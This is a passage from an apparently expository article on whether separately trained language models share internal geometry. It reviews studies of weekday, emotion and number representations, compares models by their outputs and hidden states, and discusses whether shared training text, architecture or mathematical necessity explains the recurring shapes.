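where c and Δ do not depend on the model. If L is zero, the later layers preserve distances exactly and the match is perfect. The error grows quickly from there, since the square root is already 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 1.73 for L = 1.

This assumption limits how differently two models can arrange the days. If one model gives each day its own perpendicular direction, all the days are equally far apart. To arrange them in an evenly spaced circle, later layers would have to change some of the distances by a factor of at least 1.5, which is the kind of distortion L measures.

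It is unclear whether trained language models have a small L. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is difficult to test, although common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. Gupta and colleagues found a step-like response when steering at layer 2, which suggests that L may be large. However, the largest effects were in the gaps between days, where natural hidden states may not occur.

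Nelson and colleagues also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The error averaged 13% of the diameter of the representation space after the best linear map and 15% after the best rigid map. They call the linear alignment excellent. But 13% of the diameter could be more than the size of a small shape, so we can't tell from this average whether the map preserves a weekday circle.

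### Comparing models by their outputs

Researchers can avoid the problem of coordinates by comparing output probabilities. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) does this for ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer relative of recurrent networks). For each model, the paper measures the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of texts in a common set. This distance ranks pairs in the same order as the Hellinger distance. The paper then checks whether different models rank the pairs the same way by similarity.

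The average rank agreement between outputs was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. When he measured distances between hidden states instead, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last. The output comparison gave the higher figure for all 29 pairs of models from different families with different tokenizers. Agreement was 0.91 for predictions of the next byte, so it doesn't depend on how the models split text into tokens.

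The lower figures could arise even if the hidden states contain the same structure. An equivalent model could triple one coordinate of the weekday circle in its final layer. If we rank the 21 distances between days before and after this stretch, the two rankings have an agreement of only 0.66. Picozzi applied random stretches of this kind to real models and undid them in later layers. Agreement between hidden states fell steadily, while agreement between outputs did not change.

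The 0.88 figure is robust but not very surprising, because all ten models learned to predict similar text. He also proved that models of the same text must agree more in this respect as their predictions improve. The models still differed considerably on individual texts, so they are far from distribution-equivalent. For pairs with the same tokenizer, the median distance between the square roots of their probabilities was between 0.30 and 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

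### One function, many geometries

Hidden layers have more freedom than a linear map. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and listed ways to change the weights without changing the function the network computes. They showed that a broad class of such changes affects the hidden layer in just three ways, or combinations of them:

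- **Addition.** The network gains neurons that have no net effect on the output, such as a neuron whose output weights are zero.
- **Duplication.** Several copies of a neuron share its work.
- **Scaling.** A neuron's activity grows while its output weights shrink to compensate.

Their example was XOR, a small task in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. By adding, copying and rescaling neurons, they built pairs of networks that computed exactly the same function, although the similarities between their hidden states were almost uncorrelated. They also found networks with different functions and very similar hidden states. The more spare neurons a network has, the more its hidden-state similarities can vary independently of its function.

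The same freedom could also hide a circle. For example, a network could have extra, strongly active neurons that arrange the days in a different order but whose outputs no later layer uses. PCA would then show the wrong order, as it can after a linear stretch. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the smallest weights that compute the function give a unique geometry. Language-model training often includes a mild penalty on large weights, which favors smaller weights but doesn't guarantee that training finds the smallest ones. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, although some of the same changes are possible in them. In Llama's MLPs, for example, one of each neuron's two dot products can be doubled without changing the function if the neuron's output weights are halved.

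### How similar concepts are arranged

Separately trained models often arrange concepts in similar ways. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted vectors for 21 emotion categories from twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For five of the six model families, the rank correlation between two families' patterns of similarity among the emotion vectors was between 0.74 and 0.92. The base version of the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, had a correlation of only about 0.20 with every other model. Its hidden states nearly all point in the same direction, which makes cosine similarities unreliable, so the low correlation may be a measurement problem.

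The method used to extract the vectors matters a great deal. Jeong took them from passages that describe an emotion. When he compared these with vectors from text the model wrote itself, the correlation within a single model was 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 for Mistral 7B. Studies that use different methods could therefore report different geometries for the same model.

More capable models also seem to be more alike. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how a word's hidden state moves when the prompt changes, for example from a neutral sentence to one about a typical situation involving the word. They studied 23 models and used the most capable, Qwen2.5-32B, as a reference. A model's similarity to this reference correlated strongly with its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (r = 0.78), but only weakly with its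 size (r = 0.31, not statistically significant). They acknowledge that more capable models may also have had better training data.

This resembles the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that increasingly capable models, including models of text and of images, converge on the same representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that two artefacts had inflated the evidence. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper networks score higher because the comparison picks the best match among more layers. After correction, models still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

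*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a reply from September 2026, argues that this comparison mixed up two questions. It found that agreement in vision-language models about which items are related increases with capability, both among close neighbours and across the whole dataset. Agreement about exact distances was much weaker. This is roughly what one would expect if models shared a structure but stretched it differently, although a strong enough stretch also changes which items are neighbours.

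### Days, months and numbers across model families

Researchers have found circles of weekdays in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama models, and circles of months in the same families and in Gemma 2 2B. The weekday circle is clearer in some models than in others, and its clarity also varies between layers of the same model. Engels and colleagues plotted every layer of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the weekday arithmetic prompts and saw the circle of starting days in many layers, but not all. Tiblias and colleagues found similar shapes for other dates and times in several model families.

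These are mostly separate findings of the same shape in different models. A stricter test, which none of the weekday studies ran, would fit a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's and check whether it maps one weekday circle onto the other. The map has to be fitted on texts that don't mention days, because seven average hidden states in thousands of dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some linear map will send them exactly to any seven targets, including days in the wrong order.

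Work on other concepts suggests that the test could succeed. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that token vectors are often oriented similarly relative to each other in different language models, and used this to transfer steering vectors between models with different numbers of dimensions. Picozzi moved a linear probe for eight categories of meaning from one model to another. The probe was right 66% of the time in the new model, compared with 72% in the original and 12.5% for guessing.

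Direct comparisons are most advanced for numbers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared the input vectors for numbers in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025). Similarities between numbers matched across models more closely than similarities between random word pieces, though the Phi models matched less well. They then measured how strongly the vectors repeat at each frequency as the numbers increase, and found that all eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies. This is more informative than agreement about distances, because an invertible linear map can strengthen or weaken a frequency but can't create one that is absent.

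But a strong wave doesn't guarantee a usable circle. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, other language models and simple word vectors. The peaks appeared even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. To find out which systems had learned something useful, they trained linear probes to read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10). Such a probe can't work without a wave, but a wave isn't enough, because the ten groups of numbers can have different averages and still overlap too much to be separated.

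The models were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, in some cases with the numbers altered. The table shows probe accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model and training text | Score for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85.4 |
| Transformer, at most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Transformer, at most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
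| Transformer, numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random | About 0 |
| word2vec, ordinary text | 29.3 |
| LSTM, ordinary text | About 0 |

The third row helps answer whether number circles need arithmetic, which word statistics had left open. A model that never gets two numbers together in training can't learn to add them, yet probes could still read a number's last digit fairly well and whether it was odd or even very well (85.9). The words around numbers therefore explain part of the structure, and training on numbers together adds much of the rest.

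The LSTM, an older recurrent network, had a stronger wave at period 10 than the transformer, but probes could not read the digit from it. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, made the digit readable. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the model had to process them in blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000. Both optimisers then produced circles with the same periods. When every number fitted into a single token, the task did not require modular arithmetic, and the representation varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

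### Shared text, shared training or necessity

These shapes may recur because models learn them from similar text, because transformers and their training methods favour them, or because the shapes follow mathematically from the models' predictions. Each explanation implies a different result when researchers change the training.

| Explanation | Same text, different architecture or training | Different text, same architecture and training |
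| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared text | Same shape | Different shape |
| Architecture and training | Different shape | Same shape |
| Necessity | Same final-layer shape up to a linear map, if the scores match closely | No prediction, because the models' outputs differ |

Necessity is the least likely explanation for the circles found so far. The models' predictions differ too much for the known bounds to apply. GPT-2, for example, predicts text far less accurately than Mistral 7B, yet both have the calendar circle. Most of the circles are also in earlier layers. Necessity would be a better explanation for two models whose scores are almost the same, such as a teacher and a student that imitates its scores.

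Experiments that control the training text strongly support the idea that shared text produces shared geometry. Picozzi trained three architectures on pairs of artificial languages with the same token frequencies. Changing the language changed the output geometry almost exactly as predicted, while changing the architecture had almost no effect. This is expected of outputs, because any model that learns a language well has to reproduce its probabilities. For hidden states, the best evidence is that when Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers at random and kept the architecture the same, the last digit became unreadable.

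The LSTM learned from the same text as the transformer but failed to make the digit readable, so the text alone isn't enough. For numbers, the text supplies the periodic signal, and the architecture and optimiser determine how usefully the model arranges it. Something similar may be true of days and months, since they form circles even in simple word vectors, but Fu and colleagues leave that to future work.
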